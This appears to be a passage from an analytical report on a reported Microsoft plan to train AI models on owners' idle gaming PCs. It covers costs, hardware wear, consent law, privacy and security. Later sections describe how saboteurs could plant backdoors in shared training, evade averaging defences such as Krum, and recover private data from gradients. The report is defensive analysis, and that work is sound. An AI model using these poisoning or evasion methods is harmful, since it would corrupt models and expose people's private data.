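In an older help article, Salad says that mining is no riskier for a PC's parts than gaming. It cites a video in which the YouTube channel UFD Tech found no difference in performance between a gaming card and one that had mined for two years. This is weak evidence, because a speed test on a surviving card doesn't show how many others failed, and Salad has a commercial interest in the answer. Mining is still a fair comparison for Microsoft's tasks, since both keep a card and its memory busy for long periods, and mining often runs day and night while Microsoft's tasks would run for part of the day.

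Large data centres keep better records of GPU failures. Meta reported that GPU problems caused nearly 60% of the unexpected interruptions to its Llama 3 training run, a rate equivalent to problems with about 10% of the GPUs a year. Many of these faults would not have required a new chip, however, and an H100 running around the clock at up to 700 watts is under more strain than an RTX 5060 Ti running at 180 watts for eight hours. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee followed the 18,688 GPUs of the Titan supercomputer for years and found that the GPUs' reliability depended strongly on how well they were cooled. This probably applies in homes too, where a dusty PC under a desk cools its card far less well than a supercomputer does.

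Five per cent a year is a reasonable guess for the extra risk to a home card, though anything from 1% to 10% would fit this evidence. For a card that costs about $400 to replace, a 5% risk adds an expected cost of $20 a year, or 0.7 cents per hour of training.

#### Would the pause rules protect it?

Pausing a task when the card gets too hot would prevent some damage, but the card already slows itself at dangerous temperatures. Pauses wouldn't reduce the fans' running hours unless they were long, and the card would cool during each one and heat up again afterward. A limit based only on the processor's temperature could also miss overheating memory.

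Limiting the card's power would help more. Many gaming cards lose only about a tenth of their speed when the owner cuts their power by 30%. For an RTX 5060 Ti, that cut would reduce the PC's extra draw from 250 watts to about 196. Even at the slower speed, each unit of training would use around 13% less electricity, and the card would run cooler.

#### Warranties

Graphics card warranties commonly last two or three years, so the owner of an older card would pay the whole cost of a failure. Newer cards may not be covered either. Nvidia's warranty for its own-brand cards excludes use in data centres and commercial GPU clusters. That exclusion wasn't aimed at home PCs, but a manufacturer could argue that a PC earning credits in a network of a million others belongs to a commercial cluster. Other makers' terms differ. Microsoft could settle the matter by promising to replace cards that fail during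 training. At a 5% failure rate, that would cost it about $20 per owner per year, the same amount that owners would otherwise pay.

### The break-even rate

In the application's example, credits depend on the amount of computing done, so the table gives the break-even rate per 10¹⁸ useful operations as well as per hour. The example PC takes about 28 hours to do 10¹⁸ useful operations.

| US dollars | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
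| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity per hour | $0.045 | $0.090 | $0.110 |
| Wear per hour | $0.007 | $0.007 | $0.007 |
| **Break-even credit per hour** | **$0.052** | **$0.097** | **$0.117** |
| Break-even credit per month | $13 | $24 | $28 |
| Break-even credit per 10¹⁸ operations | $1.44 | $2.68 | $3.25 |

Renting an H100 at $2.35 an hour costs $1.63 per 10¹⁸ operations. If Microsoft paid the American owner that full rate, the owner would gain about $20 a year. A $400 graphics card would then take 20 years to pay for itself, though TechRadar's *'That'll definitely bring in the year of the Linux desktop'* suggested that the scheme could help people earn back some of what they had paid for their GPU. If Microsoft instead kept a fifth of the money, as Vast.ai does, the owner would lose about $14 a year.

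Owners of the fastest cards would do better. An RTX 5090 does about four times the work for about two and a half times the power, so an American owner would break even at about $1.09 per 10¹⁸ operations. That includes the same 5% risk, applied to a much more expensive card. At the full H100 price, the American owner would gain about $20 a month, while a British owner would still lose a little.

An American who leaves the PC on all night anyway would break even at 4.3 cents an hour, but one who would otherwise switch it off would need 6.1 cents. A British owner on a cheap night-time rate of 8 pence per kWh would need only 3.3 cents.

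The typical American owner would therefore break even at about 5 cents an hour, with nothing to compensate for the noise or the trouble. The owner would need 7.2 cents an hour to make a profit of $5 a month. At that rate, Microsoft would be paying the equivalent of $2.90 for an hour on an H100, which it could have rented in March for $2.35.

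## What would owners risk, and what would they have to agree to?

Owners would let outside work run on their PCs and would give Microsoft a record of when they use those PCs. A later update could change what they had agreed to. EU law would almost certainly require Microsoft to get owners' consent first. US law has no such general rule, but regulators there have acted against companies that used people's computers secretly or buried the terms in a long licence agreement.

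The privacy, security and hardware risks need different remedies, though news coverage tends to group them, as IBTimes UK does when it lists all three in a single line. Even if a task can't touch anything else on the PC, Microsoft still learns that the owner is away from the keyboard. Malware could also arrive through a scheme that collected no usage data.

### Harmful tasks

The example PC in the second section ran 15 tasks in one night while its owner slept. If an attacker took over the coordinator, every PC in the scheme would fetch the attacker's tasks in the same way, without anyone clicking anything.

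Something similar happened to owners of ASUS computers in 2018. Attackers got into the system that ASUS uses to update its customers' PCs and sent out a doctored update program. A digital signature is supposed to prove that software comes from its maker, but it gave no protection here because the attackers had found a way to sign their version with a genuine ASUS signature. Kaspersky, the security company that discovered the attack, found that more than 57,000 of its own users had installed the program, and thought the total might exceed a million.

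Projects that use BOINC, the volunteer-computing software, are supposed to keep the key that signs their programs on a computer that never goes online. Somebody who breaks into a project's server can then send out bad data, but not a new program. Microsoft could keep its own signing key offline too.

It isn't clear how much risk the scheme would add for Windows users. Microsoft already sends updates to more than a billion PCs, and an attacker who could sign and distribute software as Microsoft could attack them without the coordinator. The scheme would add risk mainly if the new servers were less well protected than the update system, or if other people could supply the code. Outside code becomes a concern if Microsoft sells the computing to developers, who might want to send their own training programs, which could do anything the PC allows. Even a model file can be dangerous, because one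 common format can contain instructions that run when a program opens it. Microsoft could avoid most of this risk by writing the training program itself and accepting only numbers, text and settings from developers, but some jobs wouldn't fit within those limits.

An accident could also affect many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If Microsoft sent each new version of its training program to 1% of a million PCs and waited a day before sending it to the rest, a bad version caught that day would reach 10,000 of them.

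### Isolation on a gaming card

Windows gives each running program its own area of memory, and the processor stops other ordinary programs from reading it. The graphics driver, the software that controls the graphics card, keeps a similar separation in the card's memory.

This does little to protect the owner's files. An ordinary Windows program can open most documents that its user can open, so if Microsoft ran a harmful task as an ordinary program, the task could open those documents without exploiting any flaw. Microsoft would have to confine the task, for example in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) with no access to the owner's folders and no network connection except to the coordinator.

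The GPU makes confinement harder. A confined task still has to reach the card through the driver, a large, complicated program with wide powers over the PC. Nvidia and AMD fix security flaws in their drivers several times a year. Confinement can also cut a program off from the card, as with BOINC on Windows, which can't use the GPU if the owner installs it to run under a restricted account.

Some data-centre chips have stronger partitions. An H100, for example, can split into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and arithmetic units. Ordinary gaming cards can't do this, so a training task and the owner's programs would share the same units, either in turn or side by side.

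Researchers have found several ways for data to leak between programs that share a GPU. GPU.zip, a 2023 attack by researchers at several American universities, exploited the way graphics chips compress images to reduce memory traffic. Some images compress better than others, which changes how long the chip takes to process them. A malicious web page could measure those times to work out what another site was displaying, one pixel at a time. The attack took about half an hour to read a Wikipedia username on one of the test machines, but a malicious task running overnight would have hours.

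LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits published in January 2024, was simpler and faster. GPUs have small, fast working memory, and some chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear it between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left there. On a Radeon RX 7900 XT, an AMD gaming card, about 5.5 MB leaked each time the GPU ran a task. A chatbot with seven billion weights leaked a total of 181 MB while answering one question, enough to reconstruct the answer closely. The researchers found no such leak on the Nvidia cards they tested, and AMD planned a setting that would clear the memory.

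In 2025, a University of Toronto team also showed that one program could tamper with another's graphics memory. Their attack, GPUHammer, flipped bits by repeatedly reading nearby memory cells. One flipped bit could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to almost zero. In 2026, researchers reported extending this kind of attack from the graphics card to the rest of the computer.

A normal training task wouldn't perform these attacks by accident, because they all need code written for the purpose. This is another reason to keep outside developers' code off the PCs. Running tasks only when the owner is away also helps, but less than one might expect, because people leave browsers and chat windows open overnight. Microsoft could clear the card's working memory before and after every task, which would remove leftover data but wouldn't stop attacks based on timing.

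### What usage data would reveal

Miranda reports that Microsoft would analyse each device's availability history. In Miranda's example, somebody works on a PC all day and plays games for a few hours in the evening. The system would train during office hours, as long as the training didn't disturb the work.

To make that choice, the system has to work out the owner's daily routine. Checking once a minute whether the GPU is busy produces 525,600 readings a year. These would show roughly when the owner gets up, works and plays, and which weeks the PC stood unused because the household was on holiday. They might also show a new night shift or a child home from school. A burglar, an employer or the other side in a divorce could use such a record.

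More detailed readings would reveal more. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed in 2018 that they could use changes in a GPU's memory use to identify which of 200 popular websites someone was opening, with about 90% accuracy. Their program took readings far more often than a scheduler would need to, so Microsoft's monitoring wouldn't have to be this revealing. How much it exposed would depend on how often the software took readings and whether they left the PC.

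Microsoft could keep the history on the PC and have the PC request tasks when it was likely to be idle, much as available Macs do in Apple's Minions system. The coordinator would still see when a PC accepted, paused and returned each task. In the second section's example, those times alone would reveal that the owner had started a game at 18:45 and roughly when they got up the next morning. Microsoft could reduce this exposure by rounding the times and deleting them once it had awarded the credits.

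Microsoft already has a lot of information about many Windows users, particularly those who play Xbox games through a Microsoft account. The scheme might add little to what the company knows about them, but it would give it a new reason to collect and keep that information.

Training on an owner's files would be a separate and much more serious risk. None of the news accounts says that the application proposes this, and the tasks that 松本 describes wouldn't need the owner's documents, photos or messages. Owners would still need a plain promise that their files won't be used for training.

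### Defaults and later updates

An owner might agree to a limited scheme and later find that it had grown. Microsoft could begin by training its own models on idle desktops, then accept jobs from outside developers, train during light use, or include laptops. Each change might look minor in the update notes.

The default setting would matter more than any of these. The fourth section assumed that 60 million gamers had suitable cards. If the scheme were off by default and 5% turned it on, 3 million PCs would take part. If it were on by default and 5% turned it off, 57 million would. On that section's other assumptions, 3 million PCs are equivalent to 15,000 H100s and 57 million to 285,000. Buying the extra 270,000 H100s would cost about $11 billion. With the PCs, the owners would pay for the electricity. Many of those PCs would be off at night and Microsoft might not have enough suitable jobs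 for them, but even a fraction of the $11 billion would be a strong temptation to turn the scheme on by default.

Microsoft has used its customers' resources by default before. When Windows 10 came out in 2015, its Home and Pro editions used people's internet connections to upload parts of Windows updates to strangers' PCs unless the owner found the setting and changed it. The feature, called Delivery Optimization, sped up downloads and cost most people almost nothing, but it could be expensive for someone with a monthly data limit.

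### Explicit permission

松本 reports that the application mentions owners' explicit permission, and Miranda writes that the tasks would run on the computers of people who had volunteered. TechRadar's *Microsoft patent points to a future* adds "given your consent, naturally" in brackets, as if this were too obvious to explain.

According to all these accounts, the proposed scheme would be voluntary. But a patent application describes an invention and is not a commitment to customers, so Microsoft could launch a version with a different sign-up process. "Explicit permission" could also mean anything from choosing to download a separate program to clicking "Accept" during Windows setup.

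The person using the PC may also not own it. A teenager might want the credits while a parent pays the electricity bill, or a student might install the software on a university's laptop. In the EU, the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data ranges from 13 to 16, depending on the country, and many gamers are younger than that.

### EU rules

The main EU rule is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known as the reason for cookie banners. Before a company stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there, it must clearly explain the purpose and get the user's consent. The exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for whatever is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

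Microsoft's proposal would do both. Sending a micro-task to a PC stores information on it, and collecting the GPU's load and temperature means gaining access to information. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in its guidelines on the article that information counts even if the device holds it only briefly or it comes from the device's own sensors. Readings that never left the PC might fall outside the rule, but a message based on them, such as "free until 07:15", would probably count.

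Microsoft might argue that someone who joins has explicitly requested the service, so sending tasks is strictly necessary to provide it and needs no further consent. That seems reasonable for a program that people download to earn credits. The argument wouldn't work for a feature that arrived in a Windows update, because the user would have requested Windows, which doesn't need to train AI models.

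EU law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. In Planet49 (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent, whether or not the information involved is personal data. A training feature that was on by default would fail for the same reason. Microsoft would also have trouble if it made participation a condition of using Windows, since people who depend on Windows can't freely refuse.

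The usage history would be personal data if Microsoft could connect it to an account or a device. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would then require Microsoft to collect only the data it needed for scheduling, delete it when it was no longer useful, and give people a copy on request. The EU has also designated Windows a "gatekeeper" service under the Digital Markets Act, so Microsoft generally needs consent before it combines personal data from Windows with data from its other services.

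Under EU rules on digital services, a company may use an update to change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working only if the contract gives a valid reason and the change costs the consumer nothing extra. Unpaid training would cost the consumer something. This protection is clearer for a subscription such as Game Pass than for Windows, because Windows usually comes installed on a new PC, where other rules apply.

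The European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules in November 2025, so some details could change before any launch. The principle that a company must ask before using someone's device for its own purposes would be harder to remove.

### US consumer law

No general U.S. federal law requires a company to get opt-in consent in the European sense. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and the harm outweighs the benefits. A small harm can be substantial if it affects a very large number of people.

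The FTC has already applied these rules to a reward scheme. Prized was a phone app that offered users clothes and gift cards in exchange for points they earned by playing games. In 2015, the FTC and New Jersey alleged that it also secretly mined cryptocurrency, draining batteries and using up data allowances, although its makers had promised that it contained no malware. The makers settled and agreed to stop.

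Telling people in the small print may not be enough. The retailer Sears offered customers $10 to install "research" software that would track their online browsing. The software also recorded information such as bank statements and drug prescriptions, but Sears disclosed this only deep in a long licence agreement. The FTC treated this as deceptive, and Sears settled in 2009. Those customers had opted in and received money, as Microsoft's participants would, but they hadn't understood what they were agreeing to.

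Microsoft would therefore need to clearly show people the important terms before they join, including the extra electricity, the monitoring and any use by outside companies. An on-by-default scheme with a clear notice might be legal in some states, but it would risk a lawsuit. A company that uses a computer without any authorisation also risks breaking the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.

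### ESEA's secret bitcoin miner

ESEA, an American gaming league, required its players to install a program that checked for cheating in games such as *Counter-Strike*. In April 2013, the program began mining bitcoin on their graphics cards. Players noticed that their cards were hot and busy when they weren't playing, and one traced the activity to the ESEA program. The company apologised and blamed an employee, who it said had misused code from an internal test.

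New Jersey's attorney general investigated and said that the code had affected about 14,000 computers across the United States. It started mining when the owners were away. In about two weeks, it produced bitcoin worth about $3,700, or 26 cents per computer. ESEA settled in November 2013 for $1 million. It had to pay $325,000, nearly 90 times what the mining had earned, and would owe the rest only if it broke the settlement's terms within ten years. ESEA did not admit the state's allegations.

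The players had chosen to install the program and given it deep access to their PCs, because it had to examine what else was running to detect cheats. They had agreed only to that use, but an automatic update then changed what the program did. Microsoft's system would use GPUs under much the same conditions as ESEA's code did, so the technical design can't make one acceptable and the other not. ESEA's players didn't know they were taking part and received nothing for it.

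### Norton's opt-in miner

Norton Crypto is the closer comparison, because customers had to turn it on. In 2021, the antivirus company Norton added the feature to its Norton 360 package to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum on idle graphics cards. Norton kept 15% of the proceeds.

Few people outside the cryptocurrency press noticed the feature until January 2022, when angry posts about it spread online. Many customers discovered that Norton 360 had installed the mining program, NCrypt.exe, without asking them. Norton replied, correctly, that the program did nothing without permission, but customers also objected to the installation itself. To remove the file, they first had to turn off the protection that stops malware from tampering with the antivirus software.

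Norton's miner was also a poor deal. When The Verge ran it overnight on an RTX 3060 Ti, it earned roughly what the off-peak electricity cost, and it became useless once Ethereum stopped using mining. Customers can validly agree to a scheme that doesn't benefit them, so companies that offer an opt-in button should still tell people what they are likely to gain or lose.

### How gamers reacted

The published reactions to Microsoft's application are mostly hostile. TechRadar headlined one version of its story with a joke that the plan would bring "the year of the Linux desktop", meaning it would finally drive people away from Windows. In a milder headline for the other version, TechRadar wrote that Windows 11 users "would need a lot of convincing".

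The Reddit commenters in the previous section doubted the pay, but one of the two readers who commented on Wedelek's article objects on moral grounds. This reader can understand non-profit projects such as BOINC and Folding@home but calls Microsoft's idea typical preying on users. The other reader mocks a "detailed" patent on computers that send data over a network and receive an answer.

As the first comment points out, the payment calculations leave out people's motives. People gave computing power to Folding@home in 2020 because they wanted to help fight the coronavirus, and an offer of five cents an hour would have insulted many of them. Microsoft, a very profitable company, is asking for the same favour. Once it offers money, people judge the offer as a business deal, and the previous section showed that it is a bad deal for most owners.

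Some of the hostility is toward Microsoft rather than this idea. Gamers who had seen Morales's September story about freezing games to show advertisements were now reading, for the second time in two months, that Microsoft might use their leisure or hardware and pay them in credits. Neither filing is good evidence that a product is coming, but the first story can still affect how people read the second.

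Users had complained about defaults before. A forum post by lokamoka820, *Gaming Copilot AI is being trained by watching you play games*, passes on users' reports that Microsoft's AI assistant for gamers was capturing their screens for training and that the setting was on by default. The post advises readers to be skeptical of these reports and describes one Windows 11 PC that didn't have the setting at all. Microsoft said in October 2025 that the assistant took screenshots only while somebody was using it and that the company didn't train models on them, though it might train on what players typed or said to the assistant. The original claim was therefore at least partly wrong, but many people found it easy to believe.

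Microsoft's Recall feature had made such claims more believable. Recall frequently takes screenshots so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to turn it on by default on new PCs. Security researchers objected, and within three weeks the company said that it would be off unless the user turned it on. Both Microsoft's sceptics and its defenders can cite the episode.

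Comment threads can show which objections people have, but not what most Windows users think. Annoyed people are more likely to comment than people who find the scheme mildly interesting, readers vote the funniest insults to the top, and journalists then quote those. Even if 90% of gamers hated the idea, the other 10% would have 6 million PCs under the fourth section's assumptions.

### The case for an opt-in scheme

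People already rent out their graphics cards through Vast.ai and Salad, and others donate computing time to scientific projects. They accept the risks of running outside tasks for organizations much smaller than Microsoft. Microsoft has more security staff than any of these services, controls the operating system that would have to confine the tasks, and has far more to lose from a scandal. An owner who intends to lend out a graphics card anyway might well be safer with Microsoft.

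An opt-in scheme would also attract the people it suits best. Someone with solar panels and a battery, a cold spare room and a fast graphics card could make money where the average owner would lose it. Someone else might like to contribute to a medical model. Most gamers' lack of interest isn't a good reason to stop these people, provided that those who aren't interested can ignore the scheme completely.

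To make that possible, Microsoft should offer the software as a separate download, which would avoid Norton's mistake of installing it for everyone. It should ask for separate consent to run outside developers' jobs, and ask again before any update that expands the scheme. The program could show the owner which job is running, whom it is for, and the estimated cost of the electricity used, based on the price on their own bill. A visible button should stop the work at once and let the owner keep any credits already earned.

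All this would keep participation low, and Microsoft would lose some participants with each new question it asked. But even 5% participation would save it only about a day and a half of capital spending. Microsoft would be foolish to risk the trust of Windows users for that by not making the scheme opt-in.

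## How could Microsoft trust the results and protect its models?

Microsoft could catch most cheats and faulty graphics cards by repeating a small random share of their work. Stopping someone who wants to damage the model would be harder. Microsoft also has no reliable way to hide a model or its training data from the people whose PCs do the training, so the scheme suits models and data that Microsoft would be willing to publish.

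松本 and 快科技 both report that the coordinator would check returned results, but neither says how. The coordinator might drop unreliable devices, give their updates less influence, or repeat more of their work, all of which would be consistent with both reports.

### Why results go wrong

Hardware faults can corrupt results by accident. If a fault flips one bit of the number 0.01 in the usual 32-bit format, the result can be as large as 3.4 × 10³⁶. Data-centre GPUs have memory that detects and repairs most such flips, while gaming cards usually have weaker protection or have it turned off. In 2010, Imran Haque and Vijay Pande of Stanford University reported memory tests on more than 20,000 computers in the Folding@home network. Two-thirds of the GPUs made occasional errors, although similar cards made none in the laboratory. Those cards are long obsolete, so the figure is weak evidence of today's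 error rate, but gamers still run cards in hot rooms and above their rated speeds.

Other wrong results would come from people who want credits without doing the work. A modified program could return random numbers, or train on a tenth of the examples and send back a plausible update. Some SETI@home participants cheated to move up its rankings, even though the project paid nothing.

A saboteur would do the work but change the result. The most worrying kind of sabotage is a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally except on inputs that the attacker has chosen. In 2018, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues at Cornell Tech showed that a single participant could plant one in a single round of shared training. In one test, the model still recognised most images correctly but labelled cars with racing stripes as birds. The attacker multiplied the harmful update by roughly the number of participants,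 so that it survived being averaged with everyone else's updates.

### Doing every task twice

The coordinator can send each task to two PCs and accept the result if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the task to a third PC and takes the majority answer. Many BOINC projects work this way. This method catches nearly all accidental errors, since two faulty cards are very unlikely to make the same mistake.

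However, running every task twice would halve the useful output. The million PCs in the fourth section would do the work of 4,150 H100s instead of 8,300, and Microsoft would owe credits for both copies. An American owner needs $1.44 per 10¹⁸ operations to break even, so duplicated work would cost at least $2.88. Renting an H100 for the same work costs $1.63, so Microsoft would save money by doing that instead.

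Two PCs can also agree on a wrong answer if one person controls both. Suppose someone owns 1% of the PCs and has them all return the same fake result. If the coordinator picks PCs at random and one of these machines gets a task, the second copy has only about a 1% chance of going to another of them. The trick works much better if the coordinator has to choose from a small group, such as PCs with the same unusual graphics card.

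### Spot checks

Repeating a random 5% of tasks adds only about 5% to the computing. The coordinator has a 5% chance of catching a device that cheats on one task, but about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of catching one that cheats on 20. The example PC completed 16 tasks in an evening and night. If it faked them all, the coordinator would have a 56% chance of catching it by morning, and a 99.7% chance within a week if it continued at that rate.

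Microsoft would also need to punish cheats, which it could do by paying credits late and cancelling them if it detects faked work. Faking a half-hour task saves the owner about 2.6 cents in electricity and wear. With a one-in-20 chance of detection, cheating stops being worthwhile if the owner would lose more than 20 times that, or 52 cents, when caught. Holding back the credits for the latest ten hours of training would be about enough.

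That deters people who want credits, but a saboteur who needs only one bad update has a 95% chance of avoiding the check and may not care about credits.

GPUs give slightly different answers even when they run the work correctly, as explained below, so a checker has to tolerate small differences. A cheater could exploit this by repeatedly making changes small enough to pass. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes adding up the differences found in hidden random checks and capping the total.

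For example, suppose the checker accepts any difference up to 1, and honest GPUs typically differ by 0.1. A cheat who shifts every update by 0.9 in the same direction passes every check, but after 1,000 updates the shifts add up to 900. If the checker repeats 5% of the updates, it makes about 50 checks, and the recorded differences would total about 5 for an honest GPU and 45 for the cheat. If the checker also limited that total to 15, it would stop the cheat after about 17 checks, or 340 updates. By then the shifts would total about 306, so the limit would reduce the damage but not prevent it.

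### Reliability scores

BOINC can repeat fewer tasks for a computer that has returned a long series of correct results. Microsoft could, for instance, duplicate a new PC's first 50 tasks and only 5% after that. At 16 tasks a day, the PC would finish the first 50 in just over three days. Over the first year, the checks would add about 6% to its work.

The saving depends on owners staying in the program. If someone removes it after three nights, a second PC will have had to repeat every task theirs completed. Salad's low average payout suggests that many people would leave that early.

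A good score also reflects only past behaviour. A graphics card can start making errors when its fan fails, and a saboteur can work honestly for three days before attacking. If malware takes over a reliable PC, the attacker inherits its score. The coordinator therefore has to keep checking every device at least occasionally.

### Averaging rules that resist outliers

The coordinator can also combine updates in a way that limits the harm from bad ones. This takes much less computation than duplication because no work is repeated. A plain average offers no protection, as the example of the faulty PC in the second section shows.

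Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL published in 2017, was an early alternative. It looks for the update that is closest to its neighbours:

1. The coordinator chooses f, the number of bad devices it wants to withstand among n devices. The method needs n to be at least 2f + 3.
2. It measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
3. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
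4. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

If five PCs return gradients of −16, −15, −14, −12 and +160 for a single weight, the plain average is +20.6, which would move the weight in the wrong direction. With f = 1, Krum scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 5, 2, 5, 13 and 59,860, so Krum picks −15, which has the lowest score.

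The bad value is obvious in this example, but a real update contains a huge number of changes, and the values from honest PCs vary slightly for each one. In 2019, Gilad Baruch and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University showed that attackers could hide malicious changes within this normal variation. They cut an image-recognition model's accuracy by about half by controlling 20% of the machines. They could also plant backdoors without lowering the model's normal accuracy. Their attack defeated Krum and several similar rules.

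In 2021, Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues, also at EPFL, traced part of the problem to rules that look at each round separately, which can't detect a small push in the same direction every time. Their remedy averages each machine's updates over several rounds, which cancels much of the variation in honest updates, and then limits how far any machine can pull the result. Gaming PCs that join for a night or two would provide little history to average.

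Attackers may have trouble controlling enough machines, though, since 20% of a million PCs is 200,000. In 2022, Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks with the much smaller shares of compromised devices that they considered realistic, and found that simple defences, such as limiting the size of each update, protected accuracy well. If 1,000 PCs contribute to a round and each update has the same maximum size, no single PC can supply more than about 0.1% of the total change to the model. The limit also blocks the multiplication that Bagdasaryan's attack relied on. But Shejwalkar's team studied attacks on overall accuracy, and a backdoor can do harm without affecting it.

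Microsoft could treat outliers with more suspicion than most federated learning systems can, because its coordinator would probably supply the training examples and could give every PC a similar mixture. In a federated system, a phone may return a legitimate but unusual update because its owner writes in an uncommon language, and Krum might discard it.

### Why honest GPUs disagree

Computers round the results of most arithmetic operations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. One common 16-bit format can store 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049. If a GPU adds 1 to 2,048, the result rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and adding that to 2,048 gives 2,050.

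GPUs split long sums among many arithmetic units, and different GPU models split them differently. *TAO* (2025) notes that manufacturers' programs also combine operations in different ways, and that the timing of parallel work can change the order of operations. Even a single card may therefore get different results from the same calculation unless the software fixes that order.

The differences can grow during training, because each step starts from the previous step's weights. After the 900 steps of a half-hour task, two honest PCs might return noticeably different updates. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, a protected processor rechecks a GPU's work, and it would reject every honest run if it required an exact match.

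The easiest solution is to compare results from similar computers. BOINC can send copies of a task only to computers whose arithmetic should match. With millions of PCs, Microsoft could usually find two with an RTX 4060 and the same driver version, but it would still have to make them perform operations in the same order.

Another option is to accept small differences. *TAO*, which deals with running finished models, sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, so the checker can be strict where rounding has little effect. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead aims to let a checker reproduce the particular behaviour of the GPU that did the job.

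*Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a software library from Gensyn, a company that builds a network for pooling machine-learning hardware. RepOps performs operations in the same order on different GPUs, so two PCs that do the same work correctly get results identical to the last bit. They can then compare short digital fingerprints of their work instead of sending gigabytes of numbers.

If the fingerprints differ, Verde's dispute procedure finds the cheat without repeating the whole task:

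1. Both PCs record a fingerprint of the model after every step.
2. A referee asks for the fingerprints from the middle of the task. If they match, the disagreement began later, and if they differ, it began earlier.
3. The referee keeps halving the range. For 900 steps, it needs about 10 rounds to find the first step where the PCs disagree.
4. It then searches within that step for the first operation with different results.
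5. It performs that one operation itself and sees which PC was wrong.

This leaves the referee very little work. But the PCs have to do all the training work twice, and at least one of them must be honest. RepOps also slows training. *Verde* reports an overhead of around 60% for a Llama model with one billion weights on an A100. The library is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so owners of AMD cards would need another version.

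The table applies these overheads to the million PCs and to the American owner's break-even rate. It assumes that RepOps would slow a gaming card as much as it slows an A100.

| Method | Equivalent in H100s | Cost per 10¹⁸ useful operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 8,300 | $1.44 |
| 5% of tasks repeated | 7,900 | $1.51 |
| 5% repeated, with RepOps | 4,900 | $2.42 |
| Every task done twice | 4,150 | $2.88 |
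| Every task done twice, with RepOps | 2,600 | $4.61 |
| Rented H100 | – | $1.63 |

Only the 5% check without RepOps costs less than the rented H100. Using RepOps just for the checks wouldn't help, because the coordinator can't reveal in advance which tasks it will repeat. Microsoft would probably have to repeat tasks on similar cards and tolerate small differences in the results.

In principle, a PC could return a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly, which the coordinator could check without repeating the work. But *TAO* reports that such systems are still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing for realistic models. That rules them out for a scheme with almost no profit margin.

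### Checking attempts at problems

A model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks are easier to check than weight updates. The coordinator can check the answer to a maths problem against a known one, or run tests on code.

But a correct answer doesn't prove that the PC used the right model. An owner could use a smaller, faster model to collect credits sooner, but the training method is designed for attempts from a recent version of the model being trained. To address this, each machine in the INTELLECT-2 run sent a compact record of the model's internal numbers along with the text.

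The coordinator can check such a record much faster than the PC can produce the attempt, because the PC has to write one token at a time, while the model can process all the tokens of an existing text together. Microsoft might therefore be able to check far more than 5% of the attempts.

### Can Microsoft hide the model?

In the simplest version of the scheme, every PC downloads the whole model. Microsoft can encrypt it during the download and on the disk, but the GPU has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. A determined owner who controls Windows, the driver and the hardware can read them at that point. If one owner in 100,000 copied the weights, a million PCs would produce ten copies, and posting one of them on a file-sharing site would make the model public.

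A stolen model would also be useful before training ended. For a fine-tuning job, the copy might contain nearly everything the developer had paid for. Sending out only a small set of added weights wouldn't prevent this, since those weights hold what the model has learned from the developer's data.

Microsoft could give each PC only part of the model, but an attacker with enough PCs might collect all the parts over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, from Pluralis, describes a defence that repeatedly changes the parts in matching ways, so the complete model still gives the same answers but a part copied today doesn't fit one copied yesterday. In tests, this added 1.6% to the training time. An attacker who tried to repair a mismatched set needed at least 60% of the data required to train a new model. The defence is promising, but it doesn't protect against someone who controls PCs holding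 all the parts at the same time. Splitting a model also requires much faster connections than most homes have.

### Training data and gradients

A PC's owner can copy any training examples the coordinator sends to it, just as they can copy weights. Removing names from medical records or company emails first would help, but people can often identify someone from the remaining details.

Keeping the examples on one machine and sending only gradients doesn't guarantee secrecy either. If the model with one weight, w, also had a second adjustable number, b, its output would be wx + b. With w = 1, b = 0, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6, the output is 4 too low. The gradient is −16 for w and −8 for b, and dividing the first by the second gives the private input, 2.

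Averaging the gradients of several examples hides the examples better. A second example with the input 1 and the answer 3 has gradients of −4 for both b and w. The averages over the two examples are −6 for b and −10 for w, and dividing the second by the first gives 1.67, which matches neither input. But large models give an attacker many more numbers to work with, so averaging over a batch doesn't always protect the examples.

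In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues at MIT reconstructed images and text from gradients by adjusting fake examples until their gradients matched the real ones. A 2024 method called DAGER, from Ivo Petrov and colleagues, recovered whole batches of up to 128 passages almost perfectly from the gradients of large language models. It tests which words could have produced the gradient. The test works when the batch has fewer tokens than the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token. A model with one billion weights might have a width of about 2,000. The PC in the third section trained on 16,000 tokens per step, so the test would fail.

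Realistic training makes other attacks harder too. Jiacheng Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that reconstruction often failed outside favourable test conditions and that simple defences could stop it. A DiLoCo-style update combines hundreds of steps, and heavy compression removes most of its numbers. These measures lower the risk, but a developer with confidential data would want a stronger guarantee than knowing that existing attacks fail.

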